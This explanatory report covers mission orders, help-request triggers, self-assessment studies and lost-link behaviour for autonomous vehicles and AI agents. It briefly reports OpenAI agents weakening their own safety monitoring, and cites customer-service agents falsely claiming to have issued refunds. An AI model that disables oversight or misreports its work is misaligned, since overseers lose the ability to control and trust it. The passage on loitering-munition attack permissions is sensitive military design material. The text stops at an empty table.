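| Hard limits | Stay at least 5 metres above the bottom, within 200 metres of the pipe and at least 50 metres from suspected munitions. |
| Abort rules | Reach the surface with a fifth of the battery left. Surface at once if the hull leaks or the position error exceeds 20 metres. |
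| Free choices | Speed, the order of the work, and detours within the limits. |
| Exceptions | If an object resembles old munitions, send a short report and survey elsewhere until a reply arrives. |
| If contact fails | Continue within the limits and surface at the agreed point by 18:00. |

The software can test some of these lines directly, because the vehicle measures its height above the bottom, its battery charge and the time. Others require a further judgement, such as whether an object "resembles" old munitions. That depends on how the team has set the recognition software, and with a cautious setting it will report many boulders as possible munitions. The 200-metre limit is a boundary on a map. Designers also use such boundaries to restrict where a weapon may attack.

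A conventional planner cannot use the first line, which states the purpose. That line is for the people who check the instructions and for any software that can interpret ordinary language. Software on the ship can use the purpose to prepare the plan but cannot help once the link fails. To use the purpose during an outage, as a lieutenant would, the vehicle must carry the software itself.

### From a written order to a checked plan

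Engineers used to enter instructions like these field by field, often in a specialised language. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can now do much of the translation. *From Intent to Infrastructure* (2026) describes an engineer asking for a formation of drones to detect vehicles over a two-by-two-kilometre area and relay video to rescue workers. The model sorts the request into tasks, numerical limits, a description of the surroundings and an order of priorities. *OrbitTAMP* prompts its model to leave a field unspecified if the operator's command does not support an entry, so that a guess is not treated as an order.

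The next step is to turn the completed form into actions. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026) use a language model to choose what a marine vehicle should do and a separate model of the vehicle's motion to determine how long each action should last. They separated these tasks because they found that language models do not account for physics and cannot predict whether a command will make the vehicle drift into an obstacle.

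A plan produced this way can read well and still be wrong, so it needs checking before it runs. The simplest check is of the plan's format. If *OrbitTAMP*'s output fails verification, the system adds a failure message to the original conversation and the model tries again.

Another check is whether the vehicle can carry out the plan. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could judge if an underwater vehicle was able to inspect a structure and then test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One version of the vehicle could do both jobs, another had no arm and could only inspect, and a third could do neither. The models always received a list of the vehicle's capabilities, and in some trials they also received a list of what each job required. With both lists, the best model,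 GPT-OSS, judged every version correctly in all five attempts. Without the requirements, it was right about the armless vehicle in only two of five attempts, and the other two models also did worse on that version. When the models were wrong, they typically answered that the whole mission was possible, even though the vehicle had no arm to hold a probe.

These were small models running on a laptop, and larger ones might need less help. But a survey ship with a poor connection to shore might have to rely on a small model, and writing down the requirements of each job takes little effort.

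Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, check a plan's logic. They work with farm robots, and their system gives the user's request to two separate copies of a language model. One copy writes the plan. The other, which does not see the plan, writes a specification in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for the order in which things must happen. Take the request to go to the northernmost tree, measure the temperature, and then take a carbon dioxide reading if it is below 30°C or a thermal picture if it is not. In simplified form, the specification is

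go ∧ X(measure ∧ X((cold ∧ X CO₂) ∨ (warm ∧ X picture)))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and X means "next". A program then generates sample sequences that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter decides whether they match the request. The arbiter can be a person, but in the experiments it was a language model from a different company. Finally, a program called a model checker explores every path through the plan and looks for one that violates the specification. When a check fails, the system sends the error back for another attempt.

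Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried fourteen missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Most of the failures came from requests that used vague terms such as "low" instead of a number. The arbiter caught one real ambiguity, in a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them.

The method has a gap where hard limits are concerned. Zuzuárregui and Carpin use a restricted form of the logic that has no symbol for "always", because no finite sample can prove that a condition will hold for ever. A team could get round this by requiring the condition only *until* the mission ends:

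(height above bottom ≥ 5 metres) U surfaced

where U means "until". But a model checker that sees only a sequence of tasks has no information about a downward current. A separate monitor on the vehicle would have to enforce the limit throughout the dive.

As another safeguard, Ellis and colleagues let the operator approve or edit each action while the mission runs. This is per-action approval, so over a broken link it fails for the reasons already given. The survey team would have to make its edits before the mission, when the operator can ask the model to add, change or remove steps.

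### Why no statement of intent is complete

All these checks compare a plan with a statement, which may itself be incomplete. Suppose a strong current keeps the water full of silt between kilometres 15 and 17 of the pipeline. Photographs taken there would be blurred, and the team has ranked sharp images above complete coverage, so the planner leaves those two kilometres until last. The vehicle keeps photographing gaps in clear water from better angles until the battery rule requires it to surface. It has kept to every limit and returned on time with a chart and sharp images of the gaps it found. But the current that stirs up the silt also carries sediment away from under the pipe, so the most dangerous gaps are probably in the part the vehicle never visited.

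The ranking is at fault because it puts any gain in sharpness above any gain in coverage, so the vehicle won't move on while it can still sharpen its pictures. The team meant that blurred pictures were useless, and could have expressed this with a threshold that put coverage first once an image showed details as small as two centimetres. But the team would probably think of this only after seeing the result.

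Zuzuárregui and Carpin report a similar problem. A farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but a robot that carried out the order would have driven out of the field. What appears to be the same request, for 300 feet of long beans, passed verification in all five attempts, because the order of the tasks was correct and the model checker had no rule that a row must fit inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need limits that apply to every mission.

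Software can also make the opposite mistake and treat an instruction as broader permission than its author intended. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Mission command deals with incomplete orders by letting subordinates depart from them to serve their purpose. Hepworth and colleagues describe a machine doing this in a fictional story about a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision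 on learning of it later.

The story is invented, so its good ending can't show how often a real machine would judge correctly. It does show a flaw in the order. The commander required a notification but didn't say what the vehicle should do if no answer came, and the 5% figure could be either a hard limit or a reason to call. A clearer order would mark each figure as one of these. The vehicle could then exceed a figure marked as a reason to call when the purpose required it, but never a hard limit. It will sometimes obey a hard limit that a sensible person would have broken, so the team should choose its hard limits with that in mind.

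Three precautions catch many of the other omissions. The first is a *read-back*, which soldiers call a back brief. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle repeats its mission, route and main constraints before it leaves. This is a weak test because repeating an ambiguous sentence doesn't make it clearer. It is much more effective to have the machine report the consequences of its instructions. If the survey vehicle's software reported that it planned to leave kilometres 15 to 17 until last and expected to cover 75% of the pipe, the team would see the problem at once. Similarly, the arbiter in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system judges sample sequences of what the robot might do, without having to read the formula.

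The team can also simulate the mission before launch, as Ellis and colleagues did with their inspection plans. Running the survey many times with different currents and visibility might show that the vehicle often skips the same stretch. But this would show up only if somebody had included silt in the simulation, and a person who thought of silt might already have written a better instruction. Simulation is better for finding out how known conditions combine than for discovering conditions nobody thought of.

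The remaining precaution is to give the vehicle a smaller job. O'Brien warns that tasks become unreliable in surroundings without dependable structure, because the knowledge built into them no longer has a clear meaning. A dive that covers only two kilometres and permits only one play leaves fewer choices to get wrong. Narrowing the job may sacrifice less than engineers expect. Zuzuárregui and Carpin collected about fifty missions from two farms, and the farmers wanted plain sequences of work and never used the conditional branches the system offered. However, the 300-foot row was one of those plain jobs, so a narrow scope reduces the number of hidden assumptions but does not eliminate them.

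The team could add an exception for silt that requires the vehicle to report if poor visibility would leave more than a kilometre of pipe without usable images. It would have to report this before improving the pictures it already has. The vehicle would then need to be able to estimate, during the dive, how much it was likely to miss.

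## How does a machine know when to ask for help?

A machine must detect an exception before it can ask for help with it. For the silt on the pipeline, that means predicting how the dive will turn out. The machine must also judge whether an answer from the ship would be worth the wait.

### What triggers a request

A team can have a machine refer a decision for six main reasons, and each needs different software.

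| Trigger | Example from the pipeline survey | How the software detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit is reached | The only detour leads more than 200 metres from the pipe | Compares a measurement with a number |
| Low confidence | The recognition software scores an object as 55% boulder | Compares its own score with a threshold |
| Sensors disagree | Sonar shows an obstacle where the camera shows clear water | Compares two readings |
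| The plan no longer meets the goal | Silt will leave a kilometre without usable images | Forecasts the result |
| An action cannot be undone | Dropping ballast to escape from a net | Looks the action up in a list |
| A listed sensitive case | Possible munitions | Recognises the object |

Limits and irreversible actions are the easiest triggers for asking for help to program, because a person has decided beforehand what they are. Irreversible actions may also be rare enough for a person to approve every one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by software agents using the company's Claude models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and about half were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. A vehicle at sea can't recover the battery charge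 it has used, so its team has to specify which losses require approval.

A machine may need to ask for help when its confidence is high, not only when it is low. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes drones, designed with firefighters, that search a river for people in the water. A drone raises an alert when its confidence that it has found someone rises above a threshold. If it reported everything it was unsure about, it might report every floating log. A person may also have to decide whether several drones have found one victim or two when poor satellite signals make the drones' positions uncertain.

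A plan that has stopped working is the hardest trigger to program, because each step may still look normal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, a robot monitor that runs two separate checks. The first compares the robot's successive planned movements to detect erratic behaviour. The second uses a model that interprets video to judge whether the task is advancing, so it can catch a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress. The survey vehicle that kept photographing the same gaps from better angles would pass the first check, but would fail the second if the model recognised the lack of progress.

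### When an answer is worth the wait

A machine should ask when the loss that a person's answer can be expected to avoid is greater than the cost of getting it:

(*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) × *L* > *W* + *A*

Here *p*ₘ is the machine's chance of error, *p*ₕ is the person's, *L* is the loss from an error, *W* is the loss from waiting and *A* is the loss from taking up the person's attention. Suppose the machine errs 5% of the time, the person errs 1% of the time and *L* is 100. Asking then reduces the expected loss from errors by (0.05 − 0.01) × 100 = 4. If we ignore *A*, the machine should ask if *W* is 3 and act without asking if *W* is 5.

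The slower the link, the higher the chance of error must be before a machine should ask for help. Suppose using a person's attention counts as a loss of 1 and each minute of waiting as a loss of 0.1. If an answer takes one minute, asking is worthwhile once the machine's chance of error exceeds 2.1%. The threshold rises to 4% if an answer takes twenty minutes and 8% if it takes an hour. A machine that errs 5% of the time should therefore ask over the twenty-minute link but act alone over the hour-long one, even though a person would have caught some of its errors.

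An unreliable link also makes asking less valuable. If an answer has a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline, the expected benefit of asking falls from 4 to 2, but the machine may still have to wait the whole time. When waiting causes a loss of 3, the machine should ask only if the chance of an answer arriving in time is above 75%.

The 5% error rate is an average, and asking for help is most valuable when the machine can tell its hard cases from its easy ones. Suppose it errs 1% of the time on nine decisions in ten and 41% of the time on the other one, which averages 5%. If the person errs 1% of the time on both kinds and each request carries a penalty of 3, asking about everything gains 1 per decision. Asking only about the hard cases gains 3.7 per decision, because each answer is worth 40 before the penalty and the machine makes a tenth as many requests.

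Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a similar choice for a language-model agent that can hand over to a stronger model partway through its reasoning. The agent continually estimates its chance of success. Shaikh proves that, under certain assumptions about the signals used for the estimate, the best policy is to hand over when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes over time.

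The rule suits decisions where someone can estimate the losses. If setting off an old shell counts as a loss of 10,000, asking is worth 400 and justifies almost any wait, but nobody can be sure of the 10,000. The team may also want to make a decision itself, even if the machine is just as accurate, because the team will have to answer for the result. Both are reasons to put such cases on a list instead of leaving them to a calculation.

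### Lessons from an office assistant

The rule so far treats asking as a single choice. Early research on *adjustable autonomy*, in which a machine changes how much it decides for itself as circumstances change, showed why that is not enough. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system their research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each user had a software agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer the user to give a talk.

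Friday learned from its user's choices which decisions to refer. At first it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room and waited too. The researchers then gave it a five-minute limit, after which it decided alone, and some of the results were worse:

- One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.
- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
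- The same agent later volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give.
- Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.

A fixed time limit could not work because reply times varied so much. Users took an average of about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If the chance of a reply is the same every minute, as the researchers assumed, a user who takes an hour on average answers within five minutes only about 8% of the time. For such a user, the limit nearly always expired before a reply came, and the decision went back to Friday.

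Scerri and his co-authors replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, *H*(5)*A* means the human has five minutes to decide before the agent takes over. They added a step called *D*, which gains time by changing the arrangements with others, for example by postponing the meeting once by fifteen minutes. Under the strategy *HDA*, the agent asks the person, gains time if no answer comes, and finally makes the decision itself.

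According to their analysis, the agent should take a decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. The time it has already waited does not count. If each minute of waiting adds the same loss and the chance of a reply stays constant, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. On a radio link, however, a long silence can be a sign that the link is down and will stay down. The case for taking the decision back then grows with time, provided that the machine's permission state includes the action.

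Allowing more time for a reply helps most when the chance of getting one is neither very low nor very high, because at either extreme fifteen extra minutes would make little difference. The survey vehicle can allow more time with little disruption to its work. It can slow down before an obstacle, or survey elsewhere while the team considers a possible shell, which adds little more than the trip back.

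The revised Fridays chose their strategies with a *Markov decision process*, a method that weighs each action by its probable later consequences. They made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control, and Scerri and colleagues judged these consistently sensible, though they were assessing their own system. Users still wanted to overrule the calculation at times, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) later applied the approach to a large number of drones and a few people, who must also divide their attention among requests.

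### How well machines judge themselves

All these calculations need the machine's chance of error in each case. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, tend to greatly underestimate it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimates, so the problem lay in the estimates. If a machine errs 5% of the time but estimates 2%, it calculates an answer's value as 1 instead of 4 and acts alone when it should have asked.

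In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write software fixes, then had a fresh copy of each model estimate whether the original's fixes worked. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model to pick open mathematical conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and then to attempt them.

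| Model and task | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software fixes | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software fixes | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software fixes | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Engineers can correct overconfidence if the estimates rank tasks in the right order. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The mathematical model scored 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A team with this record could lower all the model's estimates and still use them to decide which problems need a person. The software models scored only 0.51 to 0.58 when they reviewed finished fixes.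 Correcting their estimates would make them accurate on average but would hardly help to find the bad fixes. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, and it also seemed to improve the ranking for two of the three models.

Timing is also difficult, because a request for help is most useful before the damage is done. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of agents answering hard research questions. Confidence at the end of a task separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through no measure of uncertainty scored above 0.60. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their confidence at halfway concerned one they later abandoned. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend checking confidence at the end and restarting if it is low. The survey vehicle could start again with a photograph,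 but it could not undo dropping its ballast.

A machine may also fail to notice that it lacks information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled facts that the agent needed, so it could succeed only by noticing each gap and asking. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the database tasks, solved 91% of them with full information but under 40% when it had to ask. It found only 61% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%. The skill can be taught, since training made a smaller model ask better questions and solve more tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar gain from rewarding an agent for accurate confidence. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

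Machines with little computing power on board may be worse at judging when they need help, because they have to run smaller models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer tasks before taking any action. A large model overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and a small one by 38.

Judging a physical result from pictures is difficult too. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings of robots at work if each attempt had succeeded. The best model averaged 77% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts have made contact, no model exceeded 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success. An underwater vehicle that has to press a probe against an anode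 faces the same problem, and a contact sensor would probably help it more than a better model.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good detector sends mostly false reports if true exceptions are rare. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a true exception. A detector that catches 95% of true exceptions but also flags 2% of ordinary decisions will send, on average, 0.95 true reports and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones per 1,000 decisions, or about 21 false reports for each true one. Catching every true exception would barely change that ratio. Flagging only 0.1% of ordinary decisions would reduce it to about one to one.

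Test results can hide this problem because experimenters need plenty of failures to study. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a robot's control network. In one set of simulations, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. The researchers had moved objects so that 30% of attempts would fail. At that rate, 100 attempts produce about 30 true alarms and two false ones. If the robot failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the same monitor would raise about 30 false alarms for each true one.

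Whether 21 false reports are too many depends on how much the true one matters. If each report takes 3 units of waiting and attention, finding one true exception takes about 22 × 3 = 66 units. That is a small amount for finding an unexploded shell but a large amount for finding a blurred photograph. The calculation assumes that the operator examines the twenty-second report as carefully as the first.

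One remedy is to interrupt the operator only when two detectors both flag a decision. If each has the error rates above and they err independently, they will both flag only 0.04% of ordinary decisions, which leaves fewer than one false report for every two true ones. But the pair also misses almost 10% of true exceptions instead of 5%. Sonar and a metal detector may err nearly independently, but two programs that read the same camera image probably won't. The team also has to decide what the vehicle does when the detectors disagree, since disagreement is itself a trigger. The vehicle could save those cases for its next routine status message.

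### Exceptions the machine does not recognise

The most dangerous exception is one the software confidently treats as routine. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why recognition software often can't tell that something is new to it. In their example, a program trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other. A trigger that calls for help when confidence is low would not fire, because the program's confidence only compares the labels it knows and doesn't measure whether any of them fits.

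Another method checks whether the features a network computes for an image lie far from those of its training images. This fails when the network never learned the features that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The method scored an AUROC of 0.54 at picking out the dogs, because the network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. Larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying problem.

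On the pipeline, an old shell covered in marine growth could look like a boulder. If the software labels it a boulder with 98% confidence, the vehicle crosses no limit, finds nothing on its sensitive list and sends no report. Without a report, the team may assume that nothing is wrong.

A monitor trained on past failures has a similar weakness. When Ahmed and colleagues tested their monitor on a physical robot that had to stack two cups inside a third, the best version caught every attempt that failed at the second cup but none that failed at the first. Those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

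More thorough planning will not prepare a machine for every situation. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, ask whether a robot that parks cars would notice a pet asleep under one, and what it would do then. They also argue that existing languages cannot describe some of the conditions that designers do foresee.

Checks that do not depend on recognising the object offer some protection. The vehicle can compare its predicted speed and battery use with what it measures, and report a large difference even if it cannot identify the cause. An old net around the propeller would show up as extra drag. These checks would not reveal the shell, which has no effect on the vehicle until something disturbs it.

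An independent check of results helps when a machine wrongly reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as issuing a refund that the database did not contain. These false claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telephone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Advani notes that other differences between the tasks might explain part of the gap. Having another language model review the transcripts was much less effective, because confident wording misled the reviewers too.

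The vehicle could also send a random sample of the decisions it considers routine. If it sampled 1% of them and one in 1,000 was an unrecognised exception, the team would see, on average, one such case in every 100,000 decisions. That is too slow to protect a single dive, so the team should choose limits that would be safe even if the vehicle never sent a report. For example, staying five metres above the bottom keeps the vehicle off the shell even if the software mistakes the shell for a boulder.

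### What a report must contain

When the vehicle does recognise an exception, its report has to let a person decide without a long exchange. Agrawal and colleagues say a drone should explain a decision by giving the information it had at the time, the decision and the reason for it. Over a slow or unreliable link, the report also needs a deadline and a statement of what the machine will do if nobody answers. All this fits into one of the 30-byte acoustic messages described earlier.

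| Part | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and version of the instructions | Report 7, version 3 | 2 |
| Trigger | Possible munitions | 1 |
| Time and place | 14:22:10, kilometre 14.306, 22 metres left of the pipe | 5 |
| Measurements | 0.9 metres long, 0.2 metres wide, strong metal signal | 3 |
| Best two explanations | Shell 60%, broken pipe 30% | 4 |
| Current action | Keeping 50 metres away, surveying kilometre 15 | 2 |
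| Decision wanted | Permission to approach to 10 metres for images | 1 |
| Deadline and default | 15:10, otherwise leave the object and continue | 3 |
| Battery | 61% | 1 |
| Error check | | 2 |

These parts take 24 bytes because the ship and the vehicle share a code book, so a single byte can stand for "possible munitions". The code book needs an entry for "something else", or the vehicle will have to report an unfamiliar problem under a category that doesn't fit.

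The measurements matter because the machine's explanation may be wrong. An operator who knows that the object is 0.9 metres long and contains metal can question the label "shell". Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short note on what had gone wrong after each alarm, and for one control network the note identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases.

A picture is better still if the vehicle sends only the relevant part. A black-and-white crop of 64 by 64 pixels, compressed to a twentieth of its size, takes seven messages, or about half a minute, to send, far less than the whole photograph would. Cropping also helps software judge images, and in *FailBench* it improved the best model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

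A machine that asks for help should ask a question with a short answer. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for a person, the most common reason (35% of stops) is to offer a choice between approaches. Numbered options suit a low-bandwidth link because the person can reply with a single byte.

Harel and colleagues point out that a machine calling for help must cope with communication problems, inattention, confusion and indecision. The reply should therefore repeat the report number and the version of the instructions, so that the vehicle can't apply an answer to the wrong object or to a plan the team has replaced. The deadline must also apply to the reply. If permission to approach the shell arrives at 15:40, the vehicle may be two kilometres away with too little battery to return. In that case, it should send a new request instead of acting on the old answer.

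## What should a machine do when it can reach no one?

A deadline and a default settle a single unanswered question, but a long silence needs a lost-link behaviour for the whole mission. Designers must also decide when the machine should conclude that the link has failed, since one missing message may mean nothing. Most drones and their ground stations exchange short, regular messages called *heartbeats*. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) designed a failsafe for a small surveillance drone that treats the link as lost after three seconds without a heartbeat. A longer wait would cause fewer false alarms, but a drone under manual control keeps following the last position of the operator's sticks until the wait ends.

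### Five responses to silence

| Behaviour | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe place to stop | Blocks others, or strands the machine |
| Hold position and wait | Enough energy | The link stays down until the energy runs out |
| Return | A known position and a clear route | Hits something, or leads an enemy to the operator |
| Continue the mission | Instructions that are still right | Carries out stale intent |
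| Continue with fewer permissions | Software that can tell which actions are still safe to allow | Leaves the most valuable work undone |

Autopilots usually try several of these in turn. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, ranks the possible actions by severity: warning the operator, holding, returning, landing, and finally shutting down the controls and perhaps opening a parachute. For most failures, the drone first holds for a set number of seconds so that its operator can step in. If two things fail at once, it takes the more severe of the two actions. Operators who fly long distances can lengthen the hold so that brief dropouts don't end the flight.

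The best response also depends on what else has failed. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes that a drone over a city should hover if it temporarily loses an outside service and return to base if it permanently loses communications. If it can no longer navigate, it should look for a place to land, and if it can't land safely, it should stop its engines and open a parachute. When Shankar and colleagues' drone loses satellite navigation, it hovers for five seconds. If the signal has not come back by then, it uses its motion sensors to fly to the last waypoint it completed and lands there. They chose that waypoint because the drone had received a signal there before. Of the six emergencies their failsafe handles, they rank a lost link as the least urgent, below a low battery, lost navigation and crossing a boundary.

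Returning home may be less safe than it sounds. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) reports that users in online threads most often blamed the return-home setting when their drones flew away, though such threads are weak evidence of how often this happens. In crewed airspace, other people must also be able to predict what the aircraft will do. According to PointSixtyFive's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a copy of American guidance for air traffic controllers, each aircraft's procedure should include a route, altitudes, points to circle, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft.

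### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that can't finish its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk is minimal only compared with the car's other options. Stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, and stopping on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than driving another fifty metres with a faulty sensor.

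Spacecraft have a similar response called *safe mode*. According to NASA's *New Horizons Exits Brief Safe Mode, Recovery Operations Continue*, the spacecraft suspends its planned activities and keeps its antenna pointed at Earth to listen for instructions. A spacecraft loses little by waiting during a long cruise, but it can miss its destination if it waits during an engine burn that has to put it into orbit.

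NASA's NEAR spacecraft began such a burn near the asteroid Eros on 20 December 1998. NASA Office of Logic Design's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of 1998* (2004) explains that the engine's normal starting jolt exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low, so the software aborted the burn almost at once. A command missing from the abort script made the problem worse, and the team lost contact with the spacecraft for 27 hours. The spacecraft flew past Eros three days after the failed burn, but the asteroid's weak gravity made a second attempt fairly easy.

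Akatsuki, a Japanese spacecraft, aborted its burn for a better reason. In December 2010, it had to fire its engine for twelve minutes to enter orbit around Venus. The planet blocked its radio, so nobody on Earth could intervene. A faulty valve restricted the fuel, the engine overheated, and after 152 seconds part of the nozzle broke off and the spacecraft began to spin (Lorenz, 2015, *Back from the Brink*). The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update* puts the automatic shutdown six seconds later. Akatsuki missed Venus, but its engine was already broken, so continuing would probably not have helped. It reached orbit five years later using its small thrusters.

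The New Horizons team decided in advance that the spacecraft should keep working through a fault near its closest approach to Pluto. The Space Review's *A midsummer classic* describes how the spacecraft's computer became overloaded on 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby. It went into safe mode and lost nearly three days of observations, which the mission's lead scientist valued at far less than 1% of the total. Losing three days around the closest approach would have ruined the mission, so the engineers had disabled safe mode for that period. After a fault, the spacecraft would instead switch to a backup computer, call for help and carry on with its commands. The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* adds that a restart would take about seven minutes. The team scheduled its most important observations more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so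 that one restart could not ruin every attempt.

A team can thus specify a different lost-link behaviour for each phase of a mission.

### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

A machine can also stop doing some things and carry on with others. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, developed this idea for autonomous weapons in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He asks what evidence a weapon needs for each action it is permitted to take. Flying to a new position might need only a working navigation system, while attacking might also need a reliable identification of the target and recent contact with an operator. If a piece of evidence fails, the weapon should lose only the actions that depend on it.

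Oktenli's main concern is how the weapon regains permission for those actions. Software that treats recovery as the reverse of failure restores a permission as soon as a reading improves. He proposes an asymmetric rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Restoring a permission should require good evidence over some time, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or some combination of these. He sets no universal figure, because a defensive system facing a mass attack needs to recover faster than a weapon circling near civilians.

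Engineers call this kind of asymmetry *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20°C and off above 20°C would switch constantly when the room was near that temperature. Turning it on at 19°C and off at 21°C prevents this. A weapon can similarly switch back and forth between being allowed and forbidden to act, which Oktenli calls *permission flapping*.

Suppose that a jammed sensor still produces a normal-looking reading 10% of the time, and that the weapon checks it once a second. If one normal reading is enough, the chance of wrongly restoring the permission within a minute is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8%. If the weapon needs five normal readings in a row, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. This calculation assumes that normal readings occur at random. An enemy who can fake one may be able to fake five, so protecting against deception requires a second source that the enemy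 can't fake in the same way.

Existing autopilots do not always reverse their response to a failure when it appears to clear. PX4 keeps a failed motor marked as failed until the drone disarms, because the response to the failure may stop the motor and make it look healthy. If a satellite navigation fault clears during the initial hold, the drone resumes its mission, but once it has begun to return or land, it continues doing so. Shankar and colleagues' drone flies to a safe hovering point after losing its link and needs five seconds of unbroken contact before it resumes. After the third such interruption, it goes home even if contact is restored.

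Oktenli also wants each restored permission tied to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, the position estimate or the software changes before the weapon acts. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software agents that do high-risk work. In one example, a medical agent finds that a patient's medication list is out of date. Even after refreshing the list, the agent must refer the decision to a qualified clinician rather than act itself.

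In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that a mechanism outside the AI model should enforce these permissions, because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs may also be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed. He also wanted high-stakes actions to "fail toward inaction", meaning that the system aborts them if authorization does not arrive in time. A machine can withhold one action and continue with others. For example, a drone that can't get approval for an attack can still fly home. The spacecraft failures therefore don't necessarily count against this rule.

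### Fifty seconds of jamming

The table compares two recovery rules for a *loitering munition*, an armed drone that circles while it looks for a target. In this example, the drone receives one heartbeat a second and may attack only if it has a link, a satellite position and a steady view of the target. With fast recovery, it regains permission to attack as soon as the latest readings are good. With slow recovery, it first needs five unbroken seconds of contact and good position data, agreement between its camera and an infrared sensor, and fresh approval from the operator. The waiting times of three and five seconds come from Shankar and colleagues' design, and the rest of the scenario is invented.

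| Time | Event | Fast recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
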